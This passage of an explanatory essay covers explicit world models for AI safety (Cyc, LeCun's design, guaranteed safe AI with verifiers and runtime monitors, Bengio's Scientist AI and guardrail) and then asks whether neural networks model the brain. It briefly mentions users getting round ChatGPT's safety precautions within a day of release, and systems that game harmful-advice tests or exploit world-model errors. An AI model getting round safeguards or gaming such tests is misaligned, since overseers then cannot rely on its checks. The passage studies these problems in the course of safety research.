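2. They need to compare those consequences with what they are willing to permit, before the system acts.
3. When a prediction turns out to be wrong, they need to find the mistake and correct it without spoiling anything else.
4. A separate world model that people can read lets them do all of this. A network that goes straight from situation to action shows them only the action.

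People can therefore rely on a powerful system only if it comes with an explicit world model.

Yet people trust many things, including taxi drivers, on their record alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. But this estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

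A record also can't replace a model when the rule is about consequences. An inspector can check "Never send a route that includes the bridge" by reading the routes, but checking "Never send a courier into danger" requires working out what could happen to a courier on each route.

The steps still don't fully support the conclusion. They show that a readable world model would help, but "only if" also requires that nothing else would work. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one alternative, making the policy itself readable and proving things about it directly. They think this may often be harder, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, but they call it an empirical question.

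An AI system can plan with an explicit world model, or a separate checker can use the model to approve or reject what the system proposes. The checker is like the dispatcher in the story, the only one who needs a map. A connectionist could accept such a checker and still build the system it checks as a neural network.

### Knowledge that people can read

Doug Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, describe what this approach offers. They object that developers train language models to produce plausible text, which need not be correct. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, starting with explanation. Someone who keeps asking "Why?" should reach basic facts and be able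 to see where each one came from.

Cyc holds tens of millions of statements in formal logic, and a program draws conclusions from them. In one example, the program has to work out whether a parent is smiling while watching a daughter take her first step. It has rules that daughters are children, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the parent is not smiling, combines this with the rules until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the parent is smiling, with the chain of steps as the explanation.

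Nearly all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so it gathers arguments for and against an answer and prefers the more specific ones. Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with Fred, who lives in Vitoria in Spain. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Fred probably does too. Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish, so a program with the Basque rule would get Fred's language wrong, but anyone who read its reasoning could see which line to change. That correction would be much harder to make in a neural network.

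Cyc has had practical uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had a long list of statistical links between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation through about ten steps to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the records.

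Language models are faster than Cyc and can cover almost any topic, so Lenat and Marcus don't expect Cyc to replace them. They propose a hybrid in which Cyc checks and explains what a language model produces, and the language model helps write new statements for Cyc. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, the translation had the date touching the object, though it looked nearly right at first.

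### Planning inside a learned model

Yann LeCun also thinks language models are a dead end, but he wants machines to learn their world models by watching. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world this way than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

LeCun described a design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. One module estimates the present state of the world and another proposes a series of actions. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The system then adjusts the actions to make the total cost as low as possible:

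total cost = *C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the predicted states and *C* gives the cost of each. Engineers set part of *C* by hand, and training cannot change that part, so they would put safety constraints there. For a courier robot, *C* might assign an enormous cost to any state in which the robot is moving fast near a pedestrian. If that cost outweighs everything else, the robot will not choose a plan that it predicts will lead to such a state while a safer plan is available, however strange the request.

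However, the constraint applies to predicted states, so it fails if the model wrongly predicts an empty pavement. The cost module also has to recognise a pedestrian in the model's learned internal representation. LeCun's world model would be explicit, because it is a separate component with a known function, but people could not read it like a street map. They could test individual predictions, but would struggle to find and correct a mistake in the model.

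While LeCun was at Meta, researchers there built part of this design. In 2025 they introduced V-JEPA 2, which they trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm that used it to plan picked up unfamiliar objects and moved them elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. LeCun then left to start AMI Labs with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. In July 2026, Dina described the company as building world models rather than bigger chatbots.

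### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want something closer to the way engineers approve aircraft. Their "guaranteed safe" AI has three components besides the AI system itself. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper bound on the probability that the system will break the specification:

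*P*(violation, according to the world model) ≤ δ

Here δ (delta) is the risk that society has decided to accept. Regulators and the public can argue about the specification and the model because both are written down, even if the AI system itself can't be interpreted.

The paper grades world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The third column shows what each grade would mean in the courier's city.

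| Level | World model | Equivalent in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | The courier's habits |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A machine that shows what she would see after each turn |
| 2 | Causal models that a machine learns, which people test against their own | Machine-drawn maps, which surveyors compare with maps of districts they know |
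| 3 | Causal models that experts audit in full | A map on which surveyors have checked every street |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it fits the laws of physics | A calculation from physics of what each bridge can carry |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A guarantee that no route lists the same street twice |

LeCun's learned model would sit at about level 1. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own brakes and a looser one of the people around it. Because people are hard to predict, the model can list everything a pedestrian might do rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the plan is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but a robot that must allow for all of those actions may hardly move.

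Specifications are also difficult to write. The rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is as hard to make precise as "Leave the parcel somewhere safe", and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers can instead test for something measurable that usually accompanies harm. But a system that searches hard for ways to pass the test is likely to find advice that passes and is still harmful.

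Since Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal, AI systems have become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier now looks like the easiest of the three components to build. The world model and the specification have not become easier in the same way, because a proof checker cannot detect whether they omit something important.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to this approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. The programme has funded work on tools for building guaranteed safe systems: mathematical languages for writing world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs about them. Its original goal was a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's plans in a particular setting, such as an electricity grid.

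### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). He and his colleagues call a system "model-free" if it learns its answers directly, without first forming explicit hypotheses. This definition includes language models, so it is broader than the usual one in reinforcement learning.

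Scientist AI splits the work in two. A world model produces theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. It averages over all of them:

*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a courier comes to a bridge with a barrier in front of it and nobody working there. The workers may have forgotten to remove the barrier, or the bridge may be unsafe. If both theories are equally probable, and crossing does harm only if the second is true, the probability of harm from crossing is 0.5. An ordinary network can fit its training data equally well with either theory, so it might settle on the harmless one and send the courier across. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival has to make the data about 1,000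 times as probable for the two to end up equally probable.

Bengio and colleagues separate the two parts because they expect the world model to be much smaller than the other. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, while playing well takes a large network. A system that knows the rules can generate as many practice games as it needs, so it needs only enough real data to identify the rules. This argument is persuasive for Go and physics, but less so for a city full of people, because nobody has found a similarly short set of rules that describes one.

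LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing the idea with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026). In July 2026 it published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal safety argument about a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor's training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that it treats what people write as evidence to explain rather than text to imitate. Training also never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer, which gives it no incentive to manipulate anyone.

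A guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures each risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. If answering carries a 2% risk and withholding a 1% risk, the difference is −3.89 − (−4.60), or about 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the answer.

There is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The intuition is that hiding a serious danger takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor could hide one only by giving falsely low estimates on 20 separate questions, and each estimate was falsely low one time in ten. If the errors were independent, the probability that all 20 were falsely low would be 10⁻²⁰. But a network uses the same weights for related questions, so its errors may well not be independent. The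 proof instead assumes that dangerous patterns are rare among the networks that training could start from, and that training doesn't happen to favour them. How safe a real Predictor would be depends largely on whether those assumptions hold, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that marks claims and facts, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. For example, an honest Predictor will call a weak bridge safe if nothing in the data suggests that it is weak. This argument depends less than the 2025 proposal on a world model that people can read, and more on how LawZero trains the network. The system can list the statements behind an answer, but it doesn't give an inspector a complete world model to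 read.

LawZero's *Research* page still describes Scientist AI as a goal. Other work listed there includes an experiment on whether existing language models can tell when someone has disturbed their internal activity. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could turn the Predictor into an agent with similar guarantees, which would make it more useful but abandon the original plan of avoiding agents.

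### Certifying the whole system

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, sets the stricter condition that engineers can certify a device only if they have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with. Testing confirms the theory, which then covers the untested cases. For example, a steam locomotive is complicated, but it almost never leaves its rails, so its safety case does not have to cover how it would behave in a field or on a beach.

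Worden's main example is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but Worden thinks this shows only that it works in those 120 cases, because any other entry could be wrong. If the program used long multiplication instead, someone could prove that the method works for every pair of numbers. Worden thinks a neural network resembles the table, because the only complete theory of it is a list of billions of weights.

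This argument goes too far. If the testers picked the 120 cases at random, they can be 95% confident that at least 97.5% of the table is right, without any theory of where it came from. If more than 2.5% of the entries were wrong, the chance of passing every test would be below 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. A complete list of weights also doesn't rule out a simpler description of some of what a network does, and researchers have proved limited properties of some networks. But random tests only measure how often a system fails on cases like those tested. An attacker who looks for the wrong entries will find them, and an error rate of 2.5% is far too high for a braking system.

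Worden concludes that the world model must be conventional software, and that it must cover social life as well as physics, because the harm that AI systems do often depends on how people react. By Worden's own account, theories of social life have vague limits and predict poorly, so nobody knows how to write such software. Until someone does, the rule would be "If you don't understand it, don't let it happen", which would block much harmless activity.

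A more practical suggestion in the same paper is "Engineer AI", which would write a program together with a proof that it works. Worden asked several chatbots for a program that calculates the area of a circle from the points where it crosses the axes, with an explanation of why the answer is right. Most of the programs were correct, but some of the explanations didn't match the program. If the chatbot writes its explanation as a formal proof, ordinary software can check each attempt and reject it until one is valid, so nobody needs a theory of the chatbot. The same method would allow neural networks inside Scientist AI, which Worden otherwise criticises, as long as conventional software could check their results.

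### The cost of writing knowledge down

For Cyc's critics, its main lesson is how much work it took. Lenat and Marcus put the work at 2,000 person-years over four decades and concede that Cyc's knowledge is often still not broad or deep enough. This is roughly what Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus would have predicted. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which shares many of Lenat and Marcus's aims, reports that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside the company that owns it, possibly because it is a closed system.

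Good general rules save a lot of work. It would take about 100 million statements to tell Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and to do the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The team instead linked Cyc to the biological classification of species and added the single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

Speed was a harder problem. Cyc had a general method for drawing conclusions from its logic, but it was extremely slow, so the team built more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for quadratic equations. Lenat disclosed that the general method had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. People can still inspect each chain of reasoning, but Cyc's conclusions depend on all these reasoners and their time limits, which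 makes them harder to predict than the logic suggests.

Defenders of explicit models have two good replies. First, language models can now do much of the writing, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them write world models as readable programs for people to audit. The work then shifts to the auditors, who have to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. Second, most uses don't need a model of everything. To make a DNA synthesiser refuse the sequences of certain pathogens, engineers need to know about those sequences, but can leave out unrelated parts of the world.

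### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner can amplify a small error in its model. Suppose every route across a city takes 20 minutes, but on one route in a hundred the map shows a nonexistent shortcut that makes the trip appear to take 10. A courier who picks a route at random has a 1% chance of choosing a false shortcut. A planner that compares ten routes and takes the fastest has about a 10% chance, and one that compares 1,000 is almost certain to choose one. A more thorough search therefore makes the plan less reliable. Bengio and colleagues call such errors "false treasures" and give them as one reason learned world models have done less well outside games.

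The remedy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 is to keep many theories instead of one. Suppose ten maps fit the evidence equally well. On one, the shortcut gets a courier there in 10 minutes. On the other nine the street is a dead end, and trying it makes the trip take 30 minutes. The average time for that street is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 minutes, so the planner takes an ordinary route. This works if the maps disagree where the evidence is thin, but if all ten were copied from the same faulty survey, the average is as wrong as each of them. When they wrote, the Bayesian methods that would produce a suitable range of theories had been tried only on small, specialised problems.

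### Checking the model against reality

A proof that a plan is safe applies only to the model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Small errors accumulate, as they do for any planner, so with an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Someone also has to find the value of ε. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates itself.

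Some critics go further and doubt that anyone could model the world accurately enough, because it is too complex. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee by the right amount. They add that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case accurate world models must be possible. This second answer shows only that an AI system could have an accurate model. That model might be spread through billions of weights, and the dispatcher needs one he can read.

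Finally, advocates of explicit world models answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people see and challenge those beliefs. That is an advantage, but a proof based on the model may also make people more confident than those beliefs justify.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn and verify its world model at the same time. As the agent explores, it would improve the model's predictions and build a simpler symbolic version of the model that a verifier can check, with a measure of how far that version departs from the original. This would help most in places the agent visits often and give less reassurance about places it has never seen.

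The map also goes out of date when the bridge closes, and the dispatcher will approve routes across the bridge until someone reports the closure. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and a simple backup system that takes over when they differ. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a self-driving car on a motorway needs a backup that can bring it safely to the roadside. Engineers have to be able to trust that backup even when the main world model is wrong.

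## Whether artificial networks are models of the brain or mind

Connectionists have to consider the brain, which advocates of explicit world models can mostly ignore. The brain is connectionists' best evidence that a network can be intelligent without anyone giving it a description of the world. How far that evidence applies to artificial networks depends on how similar they are to the brain.

People who call a network a model of the brain may mean that its parts work like the brain's parts, that its activity can predict the brain's activity, or that it behaves as people do. Any of these can be true without the others. A digital watch and a pendulum clock, for example, show the same time but work by different mechanisms.

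### Whether the brain could use backpropagation

Artificial units are much simpler than neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes, its charge builds up and leaks away over time, and its branches do some of the computation. All models simplify, so this may not matter much. The learning rule is a more serious difference, because connectionists hold that a network's knowledge comes from learning.

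*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys the reasons to doubt that brains use backpropagation. Francis Crick was already raising such doubts in 1989. The best-known reason is the weight transport problem. Backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights that carry activations forward. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second connection running backwards with exactly the same strength. It has no obvious way to copy one synapse's strength to another.

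There are other difficulties with the idea that the brain learns by backpropagation. A synapse can respond only to conditions close to it, while backpropagation uses errors from distant parts of the network. A neuron either spikes or doesn't, so its output lacks the slope that backpropagation needs. An artificial network also has to finish its forward calculation, store all the activations and wait for the errors to come back before it can learn from them, whereas a brain goes on perceiving while it learns.

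In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed that the backward weights don't have to be copies of the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. In the earlier worked example, a hidden unit had a weight of 0.5 to the output and an error signal of about 0.0076. A random feedback weight of 0.2 reduces the error signal to about 0.003 but leaves its sign correct.

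A feedback weight of −0.2 would at first push the hidden unit the wrong way, making it less active on examples where the output should be higher and more active where the output should be lower. But since the hidden unit is then active mainly when the output is too high, the ordinary learning rule drives the forward weight below zero, where its sign matches that of the feedback weight.

This works in small networks and much less well in large ones. The Kolen–Pollack method does better by letting the feedback weights learn. It gives the forward and backward weights the same change at every step and shrinks both slightly. If they shrink by 1% a step, less than 1% of any initial difference between them is left after 500 steps, although neither has copied the other. Al Mubasher and Awad collect results for these methods on ImageNet, a standard test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000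 categories:

| Method | How errors reach hidden units | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Through exact copies of the forward weights | 22.9% errors with a standard network |
| Feedback alignment | Through fixed random weights | About a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy |
| Target propagation | Each layer receives a target activation instead of an error | Failed |
| Kolen–Pollack | Through weights that grow to match the forward ones | 23.9% errors with the same standard network |
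| Dendritic Localized Learning | Through signals within each unit's own branches | Competitive on small subsets only |

The methods that scale best are close relatives of backpropagation, and this is also true in networks of spiking units. A spiking network trained with a local rule, which uses only the timing of spikes at each synapse, recognised handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, while one trained with a smoothed form of backpropagation reached 85.65% on ImageNet, a far harder test. Al Mubasher and Awad attribute part of backpropagation's advantage to hardware, because today's chips suit the large synchronised multiplications it needs. They may be right, but better chips alone wouldn't provide a better local rule.

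*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) proposes a circuit that could do something close to backpropagation in the cortex. Each area has one group of neurons that represents the stimulus and another that carries errors, which travel between areas along their own pathway. The circuit learns continuously, without pausing for a backward pass. The team trained it to imitate "teacher" networks of increasing depth. It did as well as ordinary backpropagation at every depth, while two rival circuits, which calculate errors on the branches of neurons, did worse on the deeper tasks.

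The tasks were small, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The simulated error neurons could send negative signals, which real neurons can't do by firing, and Max and colleagues don't solve that problem. They also set the feedback weights to a noisy copy of the forward weights to save computing time, whereas a brain would have to learn them. The circuit makes it more plausible that a brain could approximate backpropagation, but nobody has shown that one does.

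This uncertainty doesn't undermine Rosenblatt's argument, which depends only on there being some learning rule that works. Someone who expects a language model to be intelligent because it learns like a brain has much less support for that view.

### What wiring maps show

If knowledge lies in the connections, a complete map of them, called a connectome, should reveal a good deal about what a brain does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion.

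They built a network with 45,669 units, one for each neuron in their map, and connected two units only where the map showed synapses between the neurons. A connection with ten synapses counted as twice as strong as one with five between the same types of cell. The map couldn't show how fast each type of neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is, which left 734 unknown numbers. The team set these by training the network to judge motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

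They then compared the network with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Experimenters already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and the ten best trained networks together predicted this correctly for all 32. The networks also identified the cells that respond to motion in a particular direction.

These results support the connectionist view that what a circuit does depends heavily on its pattern of connections. But the wiring alone was not enough. When the team kept the wiring and chose the 734 numbers at random, the networks still predicted the preferences for light and dark well, but not which direction of motion a cell prefers. A network built only from which types of cell connect, without the detailed wiring, also did badly. Flies develop most of this circuit without learning, so the results are evidence about how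 connections compute rather than how they store memories.

In 1979 Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", along with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) have come close to it in the MICrONS project, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut the same piece of brain into almost 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes for six months, and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

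Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used this map to test whether neurons that respond to similar things connect to each other. Neurons might connect just because they are neighbours, so the team compared connected pairs with pairs whose branches passed within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other without connecting. The connected pairs responded to more similar things, both within and between areas of the visual cortex.

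Hebb's rule would produce this pattern, and a Hopfield network has it by design. The pattern also appeared when the team trained an ordinary network of 1,000 units to classify images, using a method that doesn't build it in. Removing connections between similar units hurt performance more than removing other connections of the same strength. This is some of the better evidence that brains and artificial networks arrive at similar solutions.

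It is weaker evidence that the mouse had stored what it learned in those connections. The map is a snapshot of one animal, so it can't show whether experience or development created the pattern. Similar neurons also had slightly larger synapses, which tend to be stronger, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size.

### Synapses in cells that hold a memory

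Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. They can mark the neurons that are active while a mouse learns, for example, that a certain box is dangerous, and examine them later. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* reviews evidence of this kind for the connectionist view. In the hippocampus, a region that many new memories depend on, synapses became larger and denser where both the sending and the receiving neuron had been active during learning. These changes supported the strength of the memory.

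In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed such neurons in three dimensions and found, by contrast, that those active during learning showed no strong preference for connecting with each other. They had gained connections through unusual swellings on the sending neuron, each of which contacts several receiving branches at once. This happened whether or not the receiving neurons had been active too.

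Connectionists can accept new connections easily enough, because in an artificial network a new connection is a weight that has changed from 0 to another number. The result is harder to reconcile with Hebb's rule, which requires both neurons to be active.

Other findings cast doubt on a single mechanism. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, found that similar complex swellings became less common after mice learned to fear a place. The two results may be compatible, since a small group of marked cells can change differently from the area around it. The same laboratory had earlier found that strengthened synapses underlie this kind of memory in young mice but not in old ones, which remember equally well. Aziz, Kraev and colleagues (2019) reported in *Multi-input Synapses, but Not LTP-Strengthened Synapses,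 Correlate with Hippocampal Memory Storage* that memory in old mice instead correlates with receiving points that have more than one input.

A few researchers propose that memories are stored in molecules inside the cell, possibly in the nucleus, rather than in synapses. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which cells that aren't neurons, and have no synapses, showed two features of memory. They "forgot" along the usual curve, and they responded differently to spaced and massed repetition. This shows that something like memory can exist without synaptic connections, but not that a mouse stores its fear of a box inside single cells.

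If these researchers were right, connectionism would be wrong about the brain in a basic way, but artificial networks would still work as they do now.

### Predicting the brain's activity

A network can differ from the brain in its parts and still go through similar stages. To find out, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to an animal, and try to predict each of the animal's neurons from the network's units:

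predicted response = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the activation of one unit in the network, and researchers choose the numbers *b* separately for each neuron to fit its responses to some of the pictures. They then test the formula on the rest. A neuron's response to the same picture varies a little from one showing to the next, and no model can predict that noise, so researchers usually report the share of the repeatable variation that the formula captures. If a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 4 is noise, a formula that captures 3 of the remaining 6 scores 50%.

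In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared a network trained to recognise objects with recordings from monkeys' brains. The network's top layer captured about 48.5% of the explainable variance in a high-level visual area, nearly twice as much as earlier models, although nobody had trained it on recordings. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with human brain data. The best models predicted almost all of the explainable variance in one set of brain scans taken while people read sentences, but the scans were so noisy that even a perfect model could have reached a correlation of only about 0.32.

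Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that such scores don't show that a network and the brain share a mechanism. Suppose one of the courier's neurons responds to the smell of bread, and every bakery in the city has a blue awning. A network that detects only blue awnings will predict that neuron very well. Testing it on new bakeries won't expose the difference, because they have blue awnings too. To expose it, the researchers need to test the network on a hardware shop with a blue awning or a bakery without one.

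Psychologists run experiments that change one thing and hold the others constant, and networks have often done badly in them. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two animals, they chose the one that matched the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network did so about 22% of the time and otherwise chose the one that matched the texture. Ordinary photographs hide this difference, because things shaped like cats usually have fur. Some much larger networks have since come close to the human figure, which makes texture a weaker objection, but the difference is still a reason to doubt the scores that didn't reveal it.

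The language scores have a similar weakness. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart tend to look alike. If researchers split neighbouring scans between the fitting set and the test set, a formula can score well just because it was fitted to scans taken close in time to the test scans. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a simple measure of closeness in time outscored the language models on datasets that earlier studies had split this way. With a stricter split, sentence length, position and simple word meanings accounted for most of what the models had predicted.

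Some tests use a model to influence brain activity as well as predict it. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to pick sentences that should produce especially strong or weak activity in people's language areas, and the sentences had the expected effects in new volunteers. A model that relied on an accidental correlation would probably have failed with such unusual sentences. The model had evidently captured something that affects activity in these areas, though the areas might still process it differently.

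MICrONS provides a good example of a model that predicts the brain's responses without sharing its mechanism. Ding and colleagues used a "digital twin" of their mouse's visual cortex, a network trained directly on the cortex's recorded responses. In control experiments, the twin gave more accurate estimates of how similarly two neurons responded than direct measurements from six repeated clips did. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes such a model of the MICrONS mouse. But engineers built the twin from standard components without following the mouse's wiring, and nobody thinks those components describe its cortex.

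### Centaur and the imitation of human behaviour

A network that reproduced human choices, including the mistakes, might be a model of the mind even if we learned nothing about neurons from it. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced the most ambitious attempt, Centaur, in 2025. They further trained Llama, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The collection contains over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, in tasks that include gambling, memory and learning by trial and error.

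In each experiment the team held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant made, compared with about 57% for the models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments.

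Centaur also predicted people's choices in a version of the two-step task with a story about magic carpets, although Psych-101 included only the version about spaceships. And although the team had trained it only on behaviour, its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did.

Bowers and colleagues were unimpressed by Centaur, reporting that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. The reaction times are less damaging, because Centaur was trained on choices rather than timing. The digit recall is hard to excuse in a model of human cognition, because limited memory affects much of what people do.

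Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur follows the experiments' instructions as a participant would. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always give a particular answer, which a participant who understood it would have obeyed. In several cases Centaur still predicted the choices that people had made under the original instructions.

This can happen partly because Centaur sees a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Suppose people repeat their last choice 80% of the time in some task. A program that always predicts "the same again" will be right 80% of the time, but if it does the whole task alone, it will never change its choice. So a model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sessions by itself, and its behaviour differed systematically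 from people's.

Krebs (2005), in *Models of Cognition*, had objected to much smaller networks on more general grounds. A network with enough hidden units can learn almost any relation between inputs and outputs, so its learning one that psychologists care about is little evidence that brains do it the same way. Krebs's example is a network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1990 on short sentences made from 29 words. Its hidden units came to respond differently to nouns and verbs. But Elman had generated the sentences from 15 templates that used classes of nouns and verbs, so the distinction was already in the data.

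Centaur's success is more informative than Elman's, because Psych-101 wasn't generated from templates and Centaur had to predict people it had never seen. Krebs's main point still applies. Centaur shows that human choices have more regularity than the specialised models had captured. Psychologists can search its predictions for patterns their own theories miss, but Centaur doesn't explain those patterns, because its billions of weights are about as hard to understand as the behaviour.

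### The neuroconnectionist reply

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, think that much of this argument misses the point, because critics and enthusiasts both judge particular current networks, by their differences from a brain or by their successes. They regard artificial networks as a language in which neuroscientists can state theories, and a false theory doesn't refute the language it is stated in.

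"The neuroconnectionist research programme" takes its idea of a research programme from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Such a programme has a core of assumptions that its members don't test directly, surrounded by a belt of hypotheses that they do. For example, when planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. The neuroconnectionist core is that brain science needs complex models made of many simple parts, and that artificial networks have about the right amount of detail. The belt consists of proposals about a network's layout, its training data, what it learns to do and how its weights change. Researchers build networks that differ in one of these and test which most closely matches the brain.

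A programme like this fails if it stops producing new predictions that turn out to be true. This standard is reasonable but lenient, since supporters can always blame a failure on the belt. An earlier dissertation, *Do Connectionist Networks Model Cognition?* (2004), gave a reason for pessimism when it restored some of the neurological detail that connectionist models leave out and the models performed considerably worse. The more recent work on flies is more encouraging, because the networks predicted the fly's neurons well only when they included the detailed wiring.

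The reply also weakens the evidence from successful networks. If one network's failures don't count against the core, its successes don't count for much either. Doerig and colleagues exclude work that fits an engineering model to brain data without testing a biological hypothesis. They note that in 2014 the networks that were best at recognising objects were also best at predicting brain activity, but that newer networks recognise objects better and match the brain less well. For vision, at least, engineers have been improving networks in ways that make them less like the brain. Neuroconnectionism may be a good way to study brains, but it offers little support for the argument that a machine will be intelligent because it resembles one.

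### An experiment that could tell them apart

Two networks can fit the same recordings equally well and still work in different ways, so distinguishing them requires an experiment for which they predict different results. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with identical wiring, and in some of them a cell type that responds to upward motion in the real fly responded to downward motion. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the networks with the correct direction and 5.316 for those with the reverse, a difference of less than half a percent. But the reversed networks had also swapped the preferences of two types of input cell, one of which should respond to light and the other to dark, so a recording from either type in a real fly is enough to rule those networks out.

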